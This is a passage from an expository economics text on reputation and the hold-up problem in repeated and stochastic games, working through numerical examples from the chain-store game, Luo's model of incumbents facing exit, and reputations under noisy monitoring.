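It first bounds the number of normal phases in which she might block. She may block because she doubts that he will behave like the commitment type over the next stretch of periods. The usual bound on the number of surprises limits how often she can have such doubts, but only with high probability, because the type's behaviour is partly random. She may also block when she is nearly sure of his behaviour, if the punishment is too short to deter her. Each offence makes the next punishment longer, so the punishment eventually deters her. If it does so from phase k₁ onwards, and her doubts can account for at most N₀ phases, she might block in at most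 N₀ + k₁ phases.

A long punishment deters her only if blocking doesn't protect her. When minmax payoffs differ between states, the proof therefore assumes that a blocking action leaves her, on average, in a state with a lower minmax payoff than the plan would. She then does better to follow the plan and defend herself from the next state than to block and be punished where she is. This assumption fails in the original buyer's game, because she keeps her minmax payoff of 1 by waiting and risks falling to 0 if she installs the new system. However long a supplier punishes her for waiting, he can't push her below 1. The proof is simpler if minmax payoffs are the same in all states, because a plan that gives her more than this common level gives her something to lose by blocking.

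Once she stops blocking, play reaches a recurrent set within a limited time with probability close to one. There she may still depart from the plan, for instance because she fears the response to obeying it. The growing punishments limit these departures for the same reason as in Evans and Thomas's game. Once her departures end, both players follow the plan, and the informed player's average payoff approaches the plan's payoff to him in that recurrent set. His small random departures reduce his payoff only slightly if α is small.

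The lost phases can take a long time. If 200 phases end in an offence and the punishments last 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 200 periods, the punishments alone take 20,100 periods. At the start of the game, they carry about 87% of the weight at a discount factor of 0.9999, 18% at 0.99999 and 2% at 0.999999. The informed player can therefore bear almost any fixed number of offences, but he may need to be extremely patient.

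### How long until play settles

The proof's bound on the time needed to reach a recurrent set is simple enough to calculate. Let μ be the smallest positive transition probability in the game and |S| the number of states. A path that doesn't visit any state twice has fewer than |S| steps. If nobody blocks and each step has a probability of at least μ, play therefore reaches the recurrent set within any block of |S| periods with a probability of at least μ^|S|. After n blocks,

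probability of having reached it ≥ 1 − (1 − μ^|S|)^n.

With two states and μ = 0.2, each block of two periods succeeds with probability at least 0.2² = 0.04. Since 0.96^74 is just under 0.05, play has reached the recurrent set with probability at least 95% after 74 blocks, or 148 periods.

This bound is loose. With two states, play needs only one transition, and at 20% per period the chance of having made it passes 95% after 14 periods. The proof uses this bound because it works for any number of states and any order of events, but it gets worse quickly as the number of states grows. With five states and the same μ, it allows 9,361 blocks of five periods, or nearly 47,000 periods.

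Random departures can make the wait longer still. If the informed player has two actions, α is 0.1, and the transition requires the unusual action, then the probability of the transition is only 2% per period.

| Chance of the needed transition per period | Periods allowed by the block bound | Periods actually needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 148 | 14 |
| 2% | 14,976 | 149 |

None of these numbers depends on the informed player's discount factor, so even the loose bound suffices in the limit as he becomes very patient, though it would poorly predict how long a real relationship takes to settle.

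### What the informed player is guaranteed

In outline, the theorem covers an uninformed player who gives positive probability to a punishing type whose target plan offers her more than her minmax payoff. She must be patient, and the informed player must be much more patient. If blocking doesn't protect her, he is guaranteed nearly the payoff the plan would give him from its worst starting state. As with a government facing a crowd, the guarantee has to allow for whatever state the game is in once she is convinced, because even an opponent who can't block may do irreversible damage before then.

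Suppose also that the long-run payoffs available to the two players are the same wherever play starts. The informed player can then count on nearly the highest long-run payoff he can get while his opponent gets at least the highest of her minmax payoffs. With only one state, this is Evans and Thomas's result.

The opponent can fare very differently under the two routes, though. A buyer who can go back to the old system can always get 1 per period, so the supplier's plan has to give her more than that. Since the new system gives her 3 when he works hard and 0 when he shirks, he must work hard in more than a third of the periods. If her control is weak because the old system breaks down by itself, she can't block, and the supplier loses his main reason to treat her well. His plan then only has to give her more than 0, so he can shirk nearly all the time.

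## The hold-up problem: an investment that exposes the investor

The buyer with a safe old system is hard to win over because no punishment can hurt her while she waits. Economists call the problem in such relationships the *hold-up problem*. One party makes an investment that is useful only in this relationship, so the other can then demand most of the gain. An investor who foresees this may not invest, even if both sides would gain from the investment.

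The US military, for example, invested heavily in jet engines for its F-15 and F-16 fighters with Pratt & Whitney as the only supplier. The company was then in a strong position to demand concessions for fixing quality problems. In 1979 the Air Force commissioned General Electric to develop an equivalent engine. Contract disputes became rarer, but the military had to pay for a second engine.

### A workshop with one customer

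Suppose a seller can convert his workshop to make parts that fit only one buyer's machines. He then loses the 1 per period he would have earned from other customers. The parts are worth 3 per period to the buyer, who names a price in every period. The payoffs below are relative to what each side earns without the conversion.

| Situation | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
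| Conversion, buyer pays 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Conversion, buyer pays nothing | −1 | 3 | 2 |

If they trade only once, the buyer offers next to nothing, and the seller accepts because nobody else wants the parts. The seller expects this, so he doesn't convert, and they miss out on a total gain of 2.

If they trade forever, the conversion can be an equilibrium. This works if the seller would stop delivering for good after the first underpayment. He would lose nothing by stopping, since he would get next to nothing for the parts anyway. A buyer who cheats gets 3 once and 0 afterwards, compared with 1 in every period if she pays, so she pays if her discount factor is at least 2/3. But there is another equilibrium in which the seller never converts, because he would then deliver at any price and the buyer would pay nothing. In the game between the firm and its customers, a small chance of an honest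 type ruled out the bad equilibrium, but it doesn't here.

### Why no record can form

The buyer is now the informed player, and the seller has to guess her type. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that she is a fair type who always pays 2, and expects a normal buyer to pay nothing. If the conversion is permanent, he has a 1% chance of gaining 1 per period and a 99% chance of losing 1 per period, an average of −0.98. He doesn't convert, because he would need to think the chance of a fair type was at least 50%.

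In the next period, he faces the same decision with the same belief. The buyer has had no parts to pay for, so she has done nothing to distinguish a fair type from a normal one. His belief is still 1% after a thousand periods. The counting argument only limits how often she can surprise him, so it doesn't rule out this outcome, in which she never does.

A buyer who could commit to a price slightly above 1 would earn nearly 2 per period. Without that commitment, she earns 0 in this equilibrium, however patient she is. Unlike the government in the trade game, she can't give even a ruinous demonstration of how she would behave, because the seller would have to convert first.

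More sellers wouldn't necessarily help. If ten workshops could each convert, the first to do so would show the other nine how the buyer treats investors. But with a belief of 1%, the first would expect to lose 0.98 per period, and only the others would benefit from what it revealed. No workshop would therefore convert first unless someone compensated it for the risk.

In a more general version, the seller chooses how much to invest. The stochastic game then has one initial state and, for each size of investment, an absorbing state in which the two sides bargain. The seller alone decides whether to leave the initial state, and he can't return, so the general theorem doesn't apply.

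### An investment that wears off

A small change to the game removes the obstacle. Suppose that after each period with a converted workshop, the game returns to its pre-investment state with probability h. For instance, the special tools might wear out, leaving the seller free to serve other customers again.

The seller can then protect himself, though with a delay. If the buyer never pays, he loses 1 in each period until the workshop reverts, and he gets 0 from then on by refusing to convert again. The probability that he is still exposed after t periods is (1 − h)^t. With a discount factor of d, his worst average payoff after converting is therefore

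−(1 − d) × [1 + (1 − h)d + (1 − h)²d² + …] = −(1 − d) / (1 − (1 − h)d).

| Seller's discount factor | h = 0 | h = 0.01 | h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1 | −0.92 | −0.69 |
| 0.99 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.17 |
| 0.999 | −1 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

If h is 0, the numerator and denominator are equal, and the worst payoff is −1 at every discount factor. If h is 5%, a bad conversion lasts 20 periods on average. Losing 20 periods matters a lot to a seller who looks 10 periods ahead, but little to one who looks 1,000 periods ahead. Like the buyer who could go back to her old system, a patient seller therefore gives up almost no protection by converting.

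He also needs less confidence in the buyer. If she is fair, he can earn 1 per period by converting again whenever the workshop reverts. If she cheats him, he can stop after the first conversion, so he loses at most L, the amount in the table. Trying her out is worthwhile if the probability that she is fair is at least L / (1 + L). With h at 5%, this threshold is about 14% at a discount factor of 0.99 and 1.9% at 0.999. At about 0.9995, the original belief of 1% is enough for him to invest, which lets the buyer show how she treats investors.

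The return also gives a normal buyer a reason to behave well. Suppose h is 5% and the seller never converts again for a buyer who has cheated him. A buyer who cheats can take the parts for nothing for 20 periods on average, but then gets no more. She does better by paying 2 throughout if her discount factor is above about 0.976.

As in the trade game, patience that comes only from shorter periods changes little. Suppose the workshop has a 5% chance of reverting each year and the seller's yearly discount factor is 0.95. His worst payoff is then about −0.51. Counting in months raises his discount factor to 0.996 but lowers the chance of reverting to about 0.4% per period, so his worst payoff barely changes, to −0.50. A small h helps little if the seller can't recover his investment within the time he cares about.

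### Investing until they agree

Parties may be able to overcome the hold-up problem without reputation. The standard model allows one round of investment followed by bargaining. *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* (Che and Sákovics, 2004) instead lets the parties keep investing until they agree on the terms of trade. In this model, hold-up need not cause underinvestment if the parties are patient enough, even though neither has a hidden type.

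The following example, whose numbers are not from the paper, shows how this can work. A seller can develop a basic product at a cost of 1 or a full version at a cost of 3, and can upgrade the basic product to the full version for another 2. The basic product is worth 6 to the buyer and the full version 9. In each period, the buyer and seller are equally likely to be the one who proposes how to divide the value, so they split it equally on average if no further investment is possible.

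| Product | Total gain after costs | Seller's half of the value, less his cost |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | 2 |
| Full | 6 | 1.5 |

In the standard model, the seller makes only the basic product. The upgrade would add 3 to its value and cost him 2, but he would receive only half of the 3.

Now suppose the seller can still upgrade next period, and both sides expect him to do so if they haven't yet agreed. With a discount factor of 0.99, the buyer can wait for half of 9, which is worth about 4.46 to her today, so she won't accept half of 6. The seller then does best to upgrade next period, which earns him about 1.48 in total. He would earn 1.5 by developing the full version at once, so he does that instead, and the outcome is efficient.

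The possibility of later investment makes the efficient outcome an equilibrium, but not the only one. If both sides expect the seller never to upgrade, the buyer accepts half of 6, and the seller has no reason to spend 2 on an upgrade that would bring him 1.5.

Che and Sákovics also find cases where inefficiency is unavoidable, but they don't attribute it to sharing the gain as such. For example, if a project costs 4, is worth 6 and can't be scaled down, a seller who receives half its value loses 1 no matter how they time the investment.

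Hold-up can be even more severe than in the numbers above, so that nobody invests in the static game. Pitchford and Snyder (2004) show in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* that a related dynamic game can still have an equilibrium in which the seller invests in a sequence of steps.

### A small doubt about the seller

Marlats (2011) asked whether efficient outcomes like those in Che and Sákovics survive slight uncertainty about one party's type. In that setting, only the seller can establish a reputation, and when he can, he invests inefficiently in every equilibrium, even if the uncertainty about his type is arbitrarily small.

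The example with two products suggests why a reputation might lead a seller to invest less, though it isn't Marlats's proof. The buyer held out for half of 9 because she expected an upgrade. If she were convinced that the seller would never upgrade, she would accept half of 6, and he would earn 2 instead of 1.5. He would therefore want a reputation for stopping at the basic product. He can start building it by investing less, but the buyer can't start building a reputation for fairness until he has invested.

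The two results are compatible. Che and Sákovics assume that types are known and show that efficient investment is possible in equilibrium, while Marlats introduces a hidden type and rules out efficient investment in all equilibria. An efficient outcome is fragile if it requires the buyer to be certain that the seller isn't a stubborn type, so Marlats doubts that repeated dealings are a robust solution to hold-up, at least in this setting. As with the durable-goods shop, a reputation may benefit the party that has it while reducing the two sides' combined payoff.

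### Promises that the parties renegotiate

Even when players know each other's types, repeated dealings can encourage investment through informal agreements. Halac's *Investing in a Relationship* (2015) considers a principal who invests before a long relationship with an agent, who may then bargain for the returns. If both can observe the returns, informal contracts can lead to more investment than formal ones, because the principal invests both for the direct return and to strengthen incentives in the relationship. If the agent can't observe the returns, the principal can keep more of them, but investing does less to strengthen those incentives.

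An informal agreement protects an investor only as long as both sides honour it. Goldlücke and Kranz (2022), in *Reconciling Relational Contracting and Hold-up*, observe that economists make two incompatible assumptions about how the parties divide the gain from an investment. Those who study informal agreements usually assume that the parties can choose any equilibrium division and make it depend on who invested what. The parties can then promise to repay a seller who invests fully and give him nothing otherwise, and back the promise by threatening not to trade, so hold-up disappears. Economists who study hold-up assume that the parties bargain afresh after the investment and split the gain equally, whatever they promised before.

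Goldlücke and Kranz connect these two assumptions with a probability ρ that the parties negotiate anew at the start of a period. Past promises and offences don't count in the new negotiations, but past investments do, because they are part of the state. In a simple game with one period of investment and one of trade, a party that should get nothing as punishment for investing too little can still expect ρ/2 of the gain from trade.

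For example, suppose the seller must choose one of the two products before a single period of trade, with no discounting. Under the agreement that is best for him, he receives the entire value of the full version, 9, and nothing for the basic one. If the parties renegotiate, he receives half the value of whichever product he has developed.

| Probability of new negotiations | Seller's expected profit from the full version | Seller's expected profit from the basic product |
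|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | −1 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1.95 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 2 |

He develops the full version as long as the probability of renegotiation is at most 14/15, or about 93%. He does so even when renegotiation is this frequent because the agreement gives him so much when it holds. Goldlücke and Kranz cite experiments by Ellingsen and Johannesson to support the view that real behaviour lies between the two extremes.

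In a repeated game, a chance ρ of new negotiations has the same effect as impatience, reducing the discount factor from δ to (1 − ρ)δ. A discount factor of 0.99 with a 10% chance of new negotiations is equivalent to about 0.89 without them. In a stochastic game, renegotiation can do more harm because it cancels the promise that made an investment safe and leaves the investor exposed.

Goldlücke and Kranz isolate this extra effect in an example with an agent who works for a principal. Each can choose how much harm the other will be able to do to him, from 0 to 0.5. Greater vulnerability has no direct benefit, but it allows harsher punishments, which make more effort possible. They compare a 50% chance of new negotiations with no chance, keeping the adjusted discount factor at 0.15. Without new negotiations, both players immediately make themselves as vulnerable as possible. When new negotiations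 can occur, the players increase their vulnerability in small steps and stop at 0.3. A player who exposed himself in one large step while the other was still protected would give the other a strong position to extract payments in the next negotiation.

In a numerical example from R-bloggers' *Analyzing Relational Contracts with R*, a player makes himself vulnerable when the chance of new negotiations is 10% per period but not when it is 50%. At 50%, he expects to have to bargain from his weakened position too soon.

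Ownership can reduce the exposure directly. If the seller in the first example could still earn 0.8 per period elsewhere with his converted workshop, a buyer who paid nothing would leave him with −0.2 instead of −1. He would then convert if he thought the buyer was at least 17% likely to be fair, even with no chance of return. One argument against such protection in long relationships is that an investor who cheats also loses less when cooperation ends. Halonen found in 2002 that joint ownership, which leaves both sides with nothing if they don't trade, can work better for this reason. But Goldlücke and Kranz find that when the parties can also renegotiate punishments, harsh ones are less likely to last, and sole ownership makes efficient investment at least as easy to achieve as joint ownership does.

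## An incumbent that can be driven out: when the game may end before trust forms

In the hold-up problem, no record forms because the relationship never starts. Even when a relationship does start, the informed player can go out of business before anyone believes its record. The chain-store game, the oldest model of reputation, excludes this danger because the chain always survives to face the next rival.

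### A chain that always survives

Kreps and Wilson worked out how a chain store deters entry in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). Suppose the chain earns 2 in a town if a rival stays out, 0 if the rival enters and the chain gives in, and −1 if the chain fights. The rival gets 0 by staying out, 1/2 from an unopposed entry and −1/2 from a fight, so it enters if it thinks the probability of a fight is below 1/2. Suppose also that rivals think there is a 10% chance that the chain is a tough type, which likes to fight.

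While more than four towns remain, even a normal chain would fight for certain, so nobody enters. With four left, it would still fight often enough to keep the rival out. With three left, a normal chain fights with probability 1/3, which makes the total probability of a fight 40%, and the rival enters. If the chain fights, the belief that it is tough rises from 10% to 25%. The next rival is indifferent at that belief and stays out half the time. The fight costs the chain 1 and gives it an even chance of earning 2 in the next town, so the chain is also indifferent.

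If the chain ever gives in, rivals know that it is normal and all of them enter from then on. To avoid this, a normal chain fights early in the game, even if rivals have very little doubt that it is normal. If rivals see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is tough, they stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace the chain-store paradox to what players know about each other. If everyone knows that giving in is the chain's best response, and knows that everyone else knows it, rivals will still expect the chain to give in next time, even after a hundred fights. A slight doubt about the chain's motives makes past fights informative. Fighting can deter entry without driving the rival out, as long as it makes entry less attractive than rivals' other options. As possible examples, Milgrom and Roberts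 mention shipping lines that sent "fighting ships" against new competitors in the early twentieth century, though they admit that it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter later ones.

### When entry can finish the incumbent

*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, which Daniel Luo revised in October 2025, drops the assumption that the chain survives. The players' actions determine the probability that the game ends for good. An entrant may displace the incumbent, and the incumbent's response may affect how likely this is.

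The limit on surprises offers little protection when the incumbent can be driven out before its opponents trust it, as with the firm that risked going out of business in each bad period. An incumbent that needs 43 periods to convince its opponents, and survives each with probability 0.9, lasts that long only about 1% of the time, however patient it is.

*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) also lets the game end, but the probability that it continues is separate from the informed player's patience, and the players cannot change it. In *Replacement and Reputation* (2025), voters who remove an officeholder get a new one, whereas nobody replaces Luo's incumbent. Under some conditions, those voters almost surely end up with a commitment type whom they never replace.

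The example below uses the payoffs from Luo's chain-store section. The paper leaves the survival probabilities general, so the percentages here are only illustrative.

| What happens | Incumbent's payoff | Entrant's payoff | Chance that the incumbent survives the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 2 | 0 | 98% |
| The entrant enters, the incumbent gives in | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The entrant enters, the incumbent fights | 0 | −1 | φ |

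(The paper's heading for these probabilities describes them as chances of exit, but its calculations treat them as chances of survival.)

The incumbent collects its payoff for a period only if it survives that period. Its total payoff is the undiscounted sum over its life rather than an average, because an incumbent that is sure to disappear eventually has an average payoff of zero over an infinite future, whatever it does.

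If nobody ever enters, the incumbent earns

2 × (0.98 + 0.98² + 0.98³ + …) = 2 × 49 = 98.

If everyone enters and it always gives in, it earns 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which is 1.

Now suppose someone has entered. Giving in brings 1 if the incumbent survives, followed by a future worth 1, so it is worth 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1. A fight brings nothing today. But if it would deter everyone later, it is worth φ × 98. The incumbent prefers to fight if

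98φ > 1, or φ > 1/98.

So fighting can be better than giving in even if the incumbent survives a fight only a little more than 1% of the time. The incumbent can accept such a large risk because it would get so little by giving in.

If ε is the chance of surviving after giving in, the condition becomes φ > ε / (98(1 − ε)).

| Chance of surviving after giving in | Value of always giving in | Chance of surviving a fight must exceed |
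|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.11% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.02% |
| 90% | 9 | 9.2% |
| 98% | 49 | 50% |

An incumbent that would do well alongside its rivals needs much better odds before it will fight them. Luo calls this requirement *incentive compatibility*. The requirement holds if the incumbent would want to take the commitment action when that action earned it the full commitment payoff and any other action revealed it as normal.

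### Four results that belong together

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee the incumbent its 98. The outcome also depends on whether entrants have any doubt about its type, and on whether play must be a Markov equilibrium, in which entrants respond only to their belief about that type. For the numbers above, with φ greater than 1/98, Luo's results are as follows.

| | Any equilibrium | Markov equilibrium |
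|---|---|---|
| Entrants are sure that the incumbent is normal | anything from 1 to 98 | 1 |
| Entrants see a small chance that it always fights | possibly far below 98 | 98 |

An incumbent that everyone knows to be normal can still earn 98 if entrants stay out as long as it has fought every entry, and all enter once it has given in. The threat to fight is credible because fighting preserves a future worth 98 and giving in destroys it. But in another equilibrium everyone enters, and the incumbent always gives in and earns 1. Other equilibria give it payoffs throughout the range between 1 and 98. This is a folk theorem, like the one for the firm and its customers.

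The Markov restriction removes all of these except the worst. Entrants who are certain of the incumbent's type hold the same belief after every history, so they must act the same way whatever the incumbent has done. Fighting then gains the incumbent nothing, so it gives in, and everyone enters.

If entrants believe there is even a small chance that the incumbent is a tough type, the incumbent's payoff in a Markov equilibrium rises from 1 to 98. Giving in would now reveal that the incumbent is normal, and everyone would enter forever after. Luo proves that in every Markov equilibrium, a normal incumbent that satisfies the incentive condition always takes the commitment action.

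For the chain store, a shorter argument gives the same answer. An entrant stays out if it thinks a fight is more likely than not. If the belief in the tough type is above 1/2, nobody enters and the incumbent's future is worth 98. If the belief is between 1/4 and 1/2, an entrant would come in only if the total probability of a fight were at most 1/2, so a fight would at least double the belief and make the incumbent safe. A fight is therefore worth 98φ to a normal incumbent, which is more than the 1 the incumbent gets by giving in, so it would fight for certain. The entrant would expect this and stay out, so the incumbent's future is worth 98 at these beliefs too. The same argument then covers beliefs between 1/8 and 1/4, and repeating it reaches 1% in six steps overall.

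In the repeated game, the firm had to live through the surprises one by one. Here the players reason through the six doublings before the first period, so a short life expectancy doesn't matter. Nobody enters, so the incumbent never has to fight to build a reputation, and the belief in the tough type stays at 1%.

Li and Pei found a wide range of possible behaviour in reputation games that never end. Luo's prediction is much more specific. The incumbent is always ready to fight, and entrants never test it. This result relies on the Markov restriction and on allowing only a normal type and one commitment type. Luo leaves the case of several commitment types for later work. That case may well be harder, since adding a type that cuts its price late was enough to ruin the value of looking tough for the durable-goods shop.

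If φ is below 1/98, the incumbent gives in to the first entrant and earns 1, just as it would if entrants were sure it was normal. Luo shows that, in a broad class of games, if the incentive condition fails and entrants are confident enough that the incumbent is normal, the incumbent earns less than its commitment payoff in some Markov equilibrium.

### When giving in earns a reward

Without the Markov restriction, reputation may guarantee almost nothing. In what Luo calls the "anti-commitment" result, survival probabilities can be chosen so that the commitment payoff is as high as one likes and the incentive condition holds, yet the incumbent earns almost nothing in some equilibrium.

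Suppose the incumbent survives an entry with probability 0.1% whether it fights or gives in, and everything else is as before. The incentive condition requires only that it survive a fight more than about 0.001% of the time, so it holds with plenty of room. Now consider an equilibrium in which a normal incumbent gives in to the first entrant and, if it survives, nobody ever enters again. The first entrant comes in because it is 99% sure that the incumbent is normal. The incumbent compares

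- giving in, worth 0.001 × (1 + 98) = 0.099;
- fighting, worth 0.001 × (0 + 98) = 0.098.

It gives in, and ends up with about a thousandth of its commitment payoff.

By giving in, the incumbent proves that it is normal. Later entrants still stay out, because they are now in one of the good equilibria of the game without hidden types, where an incumbent that gives in again would face entry forever. So the incumbent can reveal its type and still deter entry, but it will almost certainly be driven out before it benefits.

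The survival odds needn't be this extreme if the incumbent has several chances to give in. In an example that isn't from the paper, the incumbent survives with probability 50% after either response, and entrants start with a 1% belief that it is the tough type. While that belief is below 1/2, each entrant comes in and a normal incumbent randomises so that the total probability of a fight is exactly 1/2. Each fight then doubles the belief and halves the chance that the incumbent is still there.

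| Fights so far | Belief in the tough type | Incumbent's expected total from here | Future promised to it if it gives in now and survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2% | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 4% | 6.1 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 8% | 12.3 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 16% | 24.5 | 48 |
| 5 | 32% | 49 | 97 |
| 6 | 64% | 98 | (nobody enters) |

The promised futures keep the incumbent indifferent between its two responses at every step. Its expected total payoff at the start is about 1.5, compared with 98 in the Markov equilibrium. The six surprises from the counting argument apply here too, but the incumbent must now stay in the game through all of them.

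Whether an incumbent gave in at once or after five fights, entrants know that it is normal, and they know nothing more about it in one case than in the other. Yet they treat the incumbent that fought five times far better, and the Markov restriction forbids this difference in treatment.

These equilibria need one more condition, which Luo partly overlooks. Luo's chain store proposition is that, for any fixed chance of surviving a fight, the incumbent's lowest equilibrium payoff shrinks towards zero as survival after giving in becomes less likely. In the proof, Luo treats the risk of exit as sunk by the time the incumbent chooses its response, but in the game as defined, that response affects survival. If the incumbent survives a fight 10% of the time and giving in only 0.1% of the time, a fight that convinces entrants is worth 9.8 and giving in can't be worth more than 0.099, so a normal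 incumbent would fight.

In that case, the six-step argument works without the Markov restriction. Even with the largest possible reward, giving in is worth at most 99ε, while a convincing fight is worth 98φ. So if φ exceeds ε by more than about 1% of ε, the incumbent gets its 98 in every equilibrium in which players choose sensibly after every history. When ε is 50%, the threshold for φ is 50.5%. The Markov restriction matters when φ is between 1.02% and 50.5%, where fighting improves the incumbent's odds barely or not at all. Luo's general anti-commitment result is unaffected, because survival is equally unlikely after either response in its proof.

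### Is the Markov restriction reasonable?

Luo gives several reasons for accepting the restriction. One is that the low-payoff equilibria are contrived, since they require everyone to expect that an incumbent will earn a complicated future reward for revealing its normal type today, even though doing so will probably get it driven out. The restriction is also mild for the incumbent, because if entrants respond only to their belief about its type, it has no need to condition its behavior on anything else.

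*Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (2016) gives some independent support for this last point. It shows that in games of fixed length, a long-lived player loses nothing by conditioning only on the short-lived players' belief and the date, whatever strategies those players use. The result assumes that short-lived players break ties in the long-lived player's favour or never face ties. But it concerns the informed player, and the equilibria in dispute depend on what the entrants do.

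For the entrants, Luo relies on two earlier results. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris found in 2013 that when short-lived players remember only a limited past, only Markov equilibria survive small private disturbances to everyone's payoffs. The intuition is that an entrant will let an irrelevant detail of the past decide its choice only if it is exactly indifferent, and a small disturbance removes that indifference. Faingold and Sannikov found in 2011 that a class of reputation games in continuous time has a single equilibrium, in which play depends only on the belief about the informed player's type. Neither result directly covers Luo's game, which is in discrete time and lets entrants see the entire past.

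Kreps and Wilson were more cautious, calling themselves "lucky" to have found an equilibrium in which entrants again need to know only the current belief and how many towns remain. This equilibrium exists because keeping one rival out is worth more than a fight costs. If it is worth less, the chain will fight only if it expects to keep several rivals away, and entrants near the end of the game must also consider what happened in the last few rounds. So a small change in payoffs can rule out equilibria that depend only on the current belief and the number of towns left, even in the game that inspired this restriction.

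A more basic objection is that much of the result comes from the restriction. Deterrence is worth 98 and giving in is worth 1 only because entrants never forgive an incumbent that has shown itself to be normal. Without hidden types, the restriction also rules out ordinary cooperation, such as a customer continuing to buy as long as the seller delivers. Informal business agreements depend on people reacting to what their partners did, even when they know their partners' type. Someone who thinks such agreements are common should hesitate to rule them out for entrants.

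The best argument for Luo's conclusion may come from the older models. In a chain-store game with a known last town, a chain that has revealed itself as normal faces entry from then on. This follows from backward induction, so it doesn't have to be assumed. The same holds in the numerical example if it has a fixed last period. Giving in is then worth at most 1, and by the six-step argument nobody enters as long as the last period is far enough away. So for φ above 1/98, the incumbent's payoff approaches 98 as the horizon grows, in every equilibrium in which players choose sensibly after every history. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it suggests that the Markov restriction has the same effect in an endless game as a distant last period has on its own in a finite one.

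How convincing this is depends on one's view of backward induction, the reasoning behind the chain store paradox. Milgrom and Roberts note that with infinitely many potential entrants, a credible threat to fight is easy to construct even without hidden types, and so are many other equilibria. A real incumbent seldom knows when its last rival will come. The Markov outcome is a reasonable prediction where fighting clearly improves the chance of survival, since the Markov restriction isn't needed there. Where fighting does little for survival, the prediction depends on the assumption that entrants won't forgive weakness.

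### Governments facing revolt

Luo applies the theory to an authoritarian government and a large population of dissidents. In each period, the government can withstand a revolt by up to a share θ of the dissidents. This strength varies slightly around an average μ, and each dissident sees only a noisy signal of it before deciding whether to revolt. If the revolt succeeds, the government falls permanently and each participant gets a payoff of 1. If it fails, the government can impose a punishment c on each participant, though doing so lowers its own payoff.

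Small amounts of noise have a large effect here. A dissident whose signal leaves her undecided has no idea whether many or few others will join, so she treats every share of participants as equally likely. The revolt then succeeds with probability 1 − θ, and joining is worth (1 − θ) − cθ to her. This is positive if

θ < 1 / (1 + c).

Dissidents revolt when the government's strength is below 1/2 if the punishment is 1, but only when it is below 1/4 if the punishment is 3. A government with an average strength of 0.4 therefore falls almost at once if dissidents expect the milder punishment, and survives nearly every period if they expect the harsher one.

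A government that has just survived would rather not punish anyone, so it needs a reputation for punishing. Let c* be the punishment it would most like to commit to. Luo finds that if the government's average strength μ is above 1 / (1 + c*), and both the noise and the variation in strength are small enough, the government gets its commitment payoff in the unique Markov equilibrium. If μ is below that threshold, the government falls almost immediately. When c* is 3, the threshold is 0.25, so governments with average strengths of 0.24 and 0.26 have opposite outcomes despite being nearly identical. Luo suggests that this could explain why similar regimes differ so much in cruelty and in how long they last.

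Because the government can be driven out, its best punishment also depends on its patience. Suppose a mild policy pays 2 per period with a 90% chance of survival, and a harsh one pays 1 with a 98% chance. Without discounting, the expected totals are 18 and 49, so a patient government prefers the harsh policy. At a discount factor of 0.5, they are about 3.3 and 1.9, so the mild policy is better. Luo proves more generally that greater patience never leads a player to commit to a less protective action. In a repeated game without exit, the best fixed action to commit to doesn't depend on patience.

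Punishment comes after a revolt has failed, so it can't affect whether the government survives that revolt. This matches the case in which an incumbent's odds are the same whether it fights or gives in. The prediction about regimes depends heavily on the Markov restriction. Without it, dissidents could leave a government in peace after it had once shown mercy, and a strong government might spare the first rebels in the hope of being left alone. Dissidents who expected this would have nothing to fear from revolting, and the government would probably fall in the first period.

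## Noisy records and the power to stop for good

The entrants in Luo's game see exactly what the incumbent has done. People deciding whether to trust someone usually know less. A diner can tell whether the meal was good but not how hard the cook tried, and an employer sees results that depend partly on luck. A patient firm can still count on its commitment payoff despite this noise, but noise limits how long a reputation can last and makes it harder to decide whether to end a relationship permanently.

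### Why a reputation fades

Suppose the firm's meals are good with probability 90% after high effort and 30% after low effort, and customers see only the meals. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that if such a firm is normal, customers eventually become certain that it is. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, however patient the firm is.

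The theorem assumes that every outcome can follow every action, so a single meal can't prove how much effort the firm made. Customers must still be able to work out any fixed level of effort from a long enough run of meals. The reputation must also be for behaviour that a normal firm wouldn't keep up if customers gave their best response to it. Constant high effort qualifies, because a firm whose customers always buy the expensive product earns 3 by shirking and only 2 by working.

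The proof is by contradiction. Suppose customers never become certain that a normal firm is normal. By Bayes' rule, their belief in the commitment type equals the average of its possible next values, and a bounded quantity with this property must eventually settle. If it settles above zero, meals have stopped changing it, so customers must expect the same meals from both types. They therefore expect a normal firm to work about as hard as the commitment type, and they buy the expensive product whatever the last meal was like. But then the firm loses almost nothing by shirking, so it shirks, which contradicts the customers' expectation.

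Each lapse does little damage, but the damage accumulates. In the table, customers start with a 50% belief that the firm is the commitment type, and they correctly predict how often a normal firm shirks.

| Share of periods in which a normal firm shirks | Belief after one bad meal | Meals until the belief falls to 1%, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 270 |
| 1% | 48.5% | 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 49.9% | 2.3 million |

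With perfect monitoring, a reputation can last forever, because a single lapse reveals the firm's type and customers can respond by leaving for good. When monitoring is noisy, a bad outcome may just be bad luck, so no single lapse has that effect.

The proof is harder if the firm can't tell what customers believe, for instance because the meaning of an outcome depends on something the customer did in private. Cripps and colleagues extend the theorem to this case, provided the commitment type doesn't randomise.

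### A loss that comes late

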